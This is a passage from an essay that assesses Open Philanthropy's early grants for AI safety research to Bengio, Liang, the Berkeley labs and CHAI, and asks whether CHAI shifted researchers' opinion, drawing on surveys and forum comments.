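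Bengio was the most important recruit. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes his group as one of the world's preeminent deep-learning labs, where many of the most talented young researchers spend time. Bengio said he could use $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount. Pineau and Precup, at McGill University, got $200,000 a year between them. Some of the funder's technical advisors had reservations about Bengio's plans, but this didn't worry the staff much because they expected disagreement in a new field.

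The terms of Bengio's grant were also clearer than CHAI's. The staff planned to talk to him after six months and then every year, and said they would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on research they found unpromising. The CHAI page should have included a similar statement.

At Stanford, Liang first received $25,000 to spend time on his application. He then planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the work, with three graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017). His topics included defending learning systems against deliberate attacks, verifying them, and getting them to estimate their own uncertainty. These topics are close to areas that the funder's advisors had recommended in 2015 but CHAI had left off its list. Two advisors reviewed his proposal and recommended it, although they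 disagreed with him and with each other about parts of it. Dewey had been skeptical of one line of research until Liang persuaded him it was useful.

The Berkeley grants were similar. In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), Levine and Dragan each promised about 20% of their time, with four graduate students, to study how robots misbehave when engineers specify their objectives carelessly. This was CHAI's founding concern, tested on learning systems. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018) describes Abbeel and Tamar's project to make learning systems more robust and easier to interpret. Steinhardt's grant, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019), paid for students working on robustness and on learning and combining people's preferences.

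Open Philanthropy continued to back respected professors, but instead of founding a new center, it paid for a fifth of a professor's time and a few students. A professor can accept that without changing careers, and the funder can stop more easily. Researchers elsewhere would have learned that money for safety research was available at several universities, which may have persuaded them more than the founding of CHAI did.

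Open Philanthropy later gave Liang's research another $1.5 million over three years and the Montreal institute, by then called Mila, another $2 million over two years.

### How much of the change came from CHAI

The little evidence there is suggests that something other than CHAI drew Bengio to AI safety. In a forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered him as "pretty dismissive" of the issue three years earlier and credited the current year's Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another said that David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, ran safety meetups at the lab and had played a significant part. If these comments date from July 2017, when the grant page appeared, the conference came too late to explain the MILA grant, because Karnofsky had already counted the money in his review of 2016. Krueger is the better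 guess. Open Philanthropy said that it had met Bengio and his students through its own conversations with researchers.

The effects that clearly run through CHAI or its people, such as its yearly workshops, are smaller. NZ Herald reported that Russell was launching a computer science course at Berkeley with input from the philosophy and economics departments. Dorsa Sadigh, a former Berkeley student, led a seminar on AI safety at Stanford, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* lists a $6,500 grant for speakers' travel. The seminar is an example of a field spreading from one university to another at very little cost, but Sadigh was interested in AI safety before CHAI existed.

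The fourth edition of Russell's textbook, which includes his new model of AI, probably reached the most people, and most of its readers will never open a paper on AI safety. But he could have revised it without the center.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave some support to the claim that the research itself helped. He told Quanta Magazine (2020) that Russell's team had "greatly clarified the problem" and helped specify what researchers were aiming at. Christiano knew the subject well, but he had been working on it since before the grant and had advised Open Philanthropy. His praise shows that CHAI was useful to people already in the field, but not whether it brought in people from outside.

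For those people, the best evidence is the repeated survey question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put Russell's argument to researchers again, summarized as the claim that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." This time 41% called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field, for a total of 54%, up from 39% in 2016. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents still didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other things.

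Open Philanthropy wanted to see a rise like this one, 15 points in seven years, and CHAI may have contributed to it. But the survey included an explanation of the argument, so researchers could answer without having heard of CHAI. Over the same period, language models went from a research subject to products with many millions of users, and it is much easier to take seriously a system that follows instructions literally but gets the intention wrong when you have used one. The two samples may also differ, since the later survey reached far more people. If CHAI had been the main cause, opinion should have moved most among people who had learned AI from Russell's book or worked near Berkeley, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

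Other evidence suggests that the message spread slowly. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), which proposes its own definition of alignment, states that AI practitioners were "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem or do not seem to care." This is an impression rather than a count, and people who propose a new definition have a reason to find the old one neglected. But they wrote it four years after the grant, having read the alignment literature and thought it too vague to be useful.

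The grants to Liang and Bengio also can't show what universities would have done without Open Philanthropy's money. Neither researcher was part of CHAI, but Open Philanthropy funded both.
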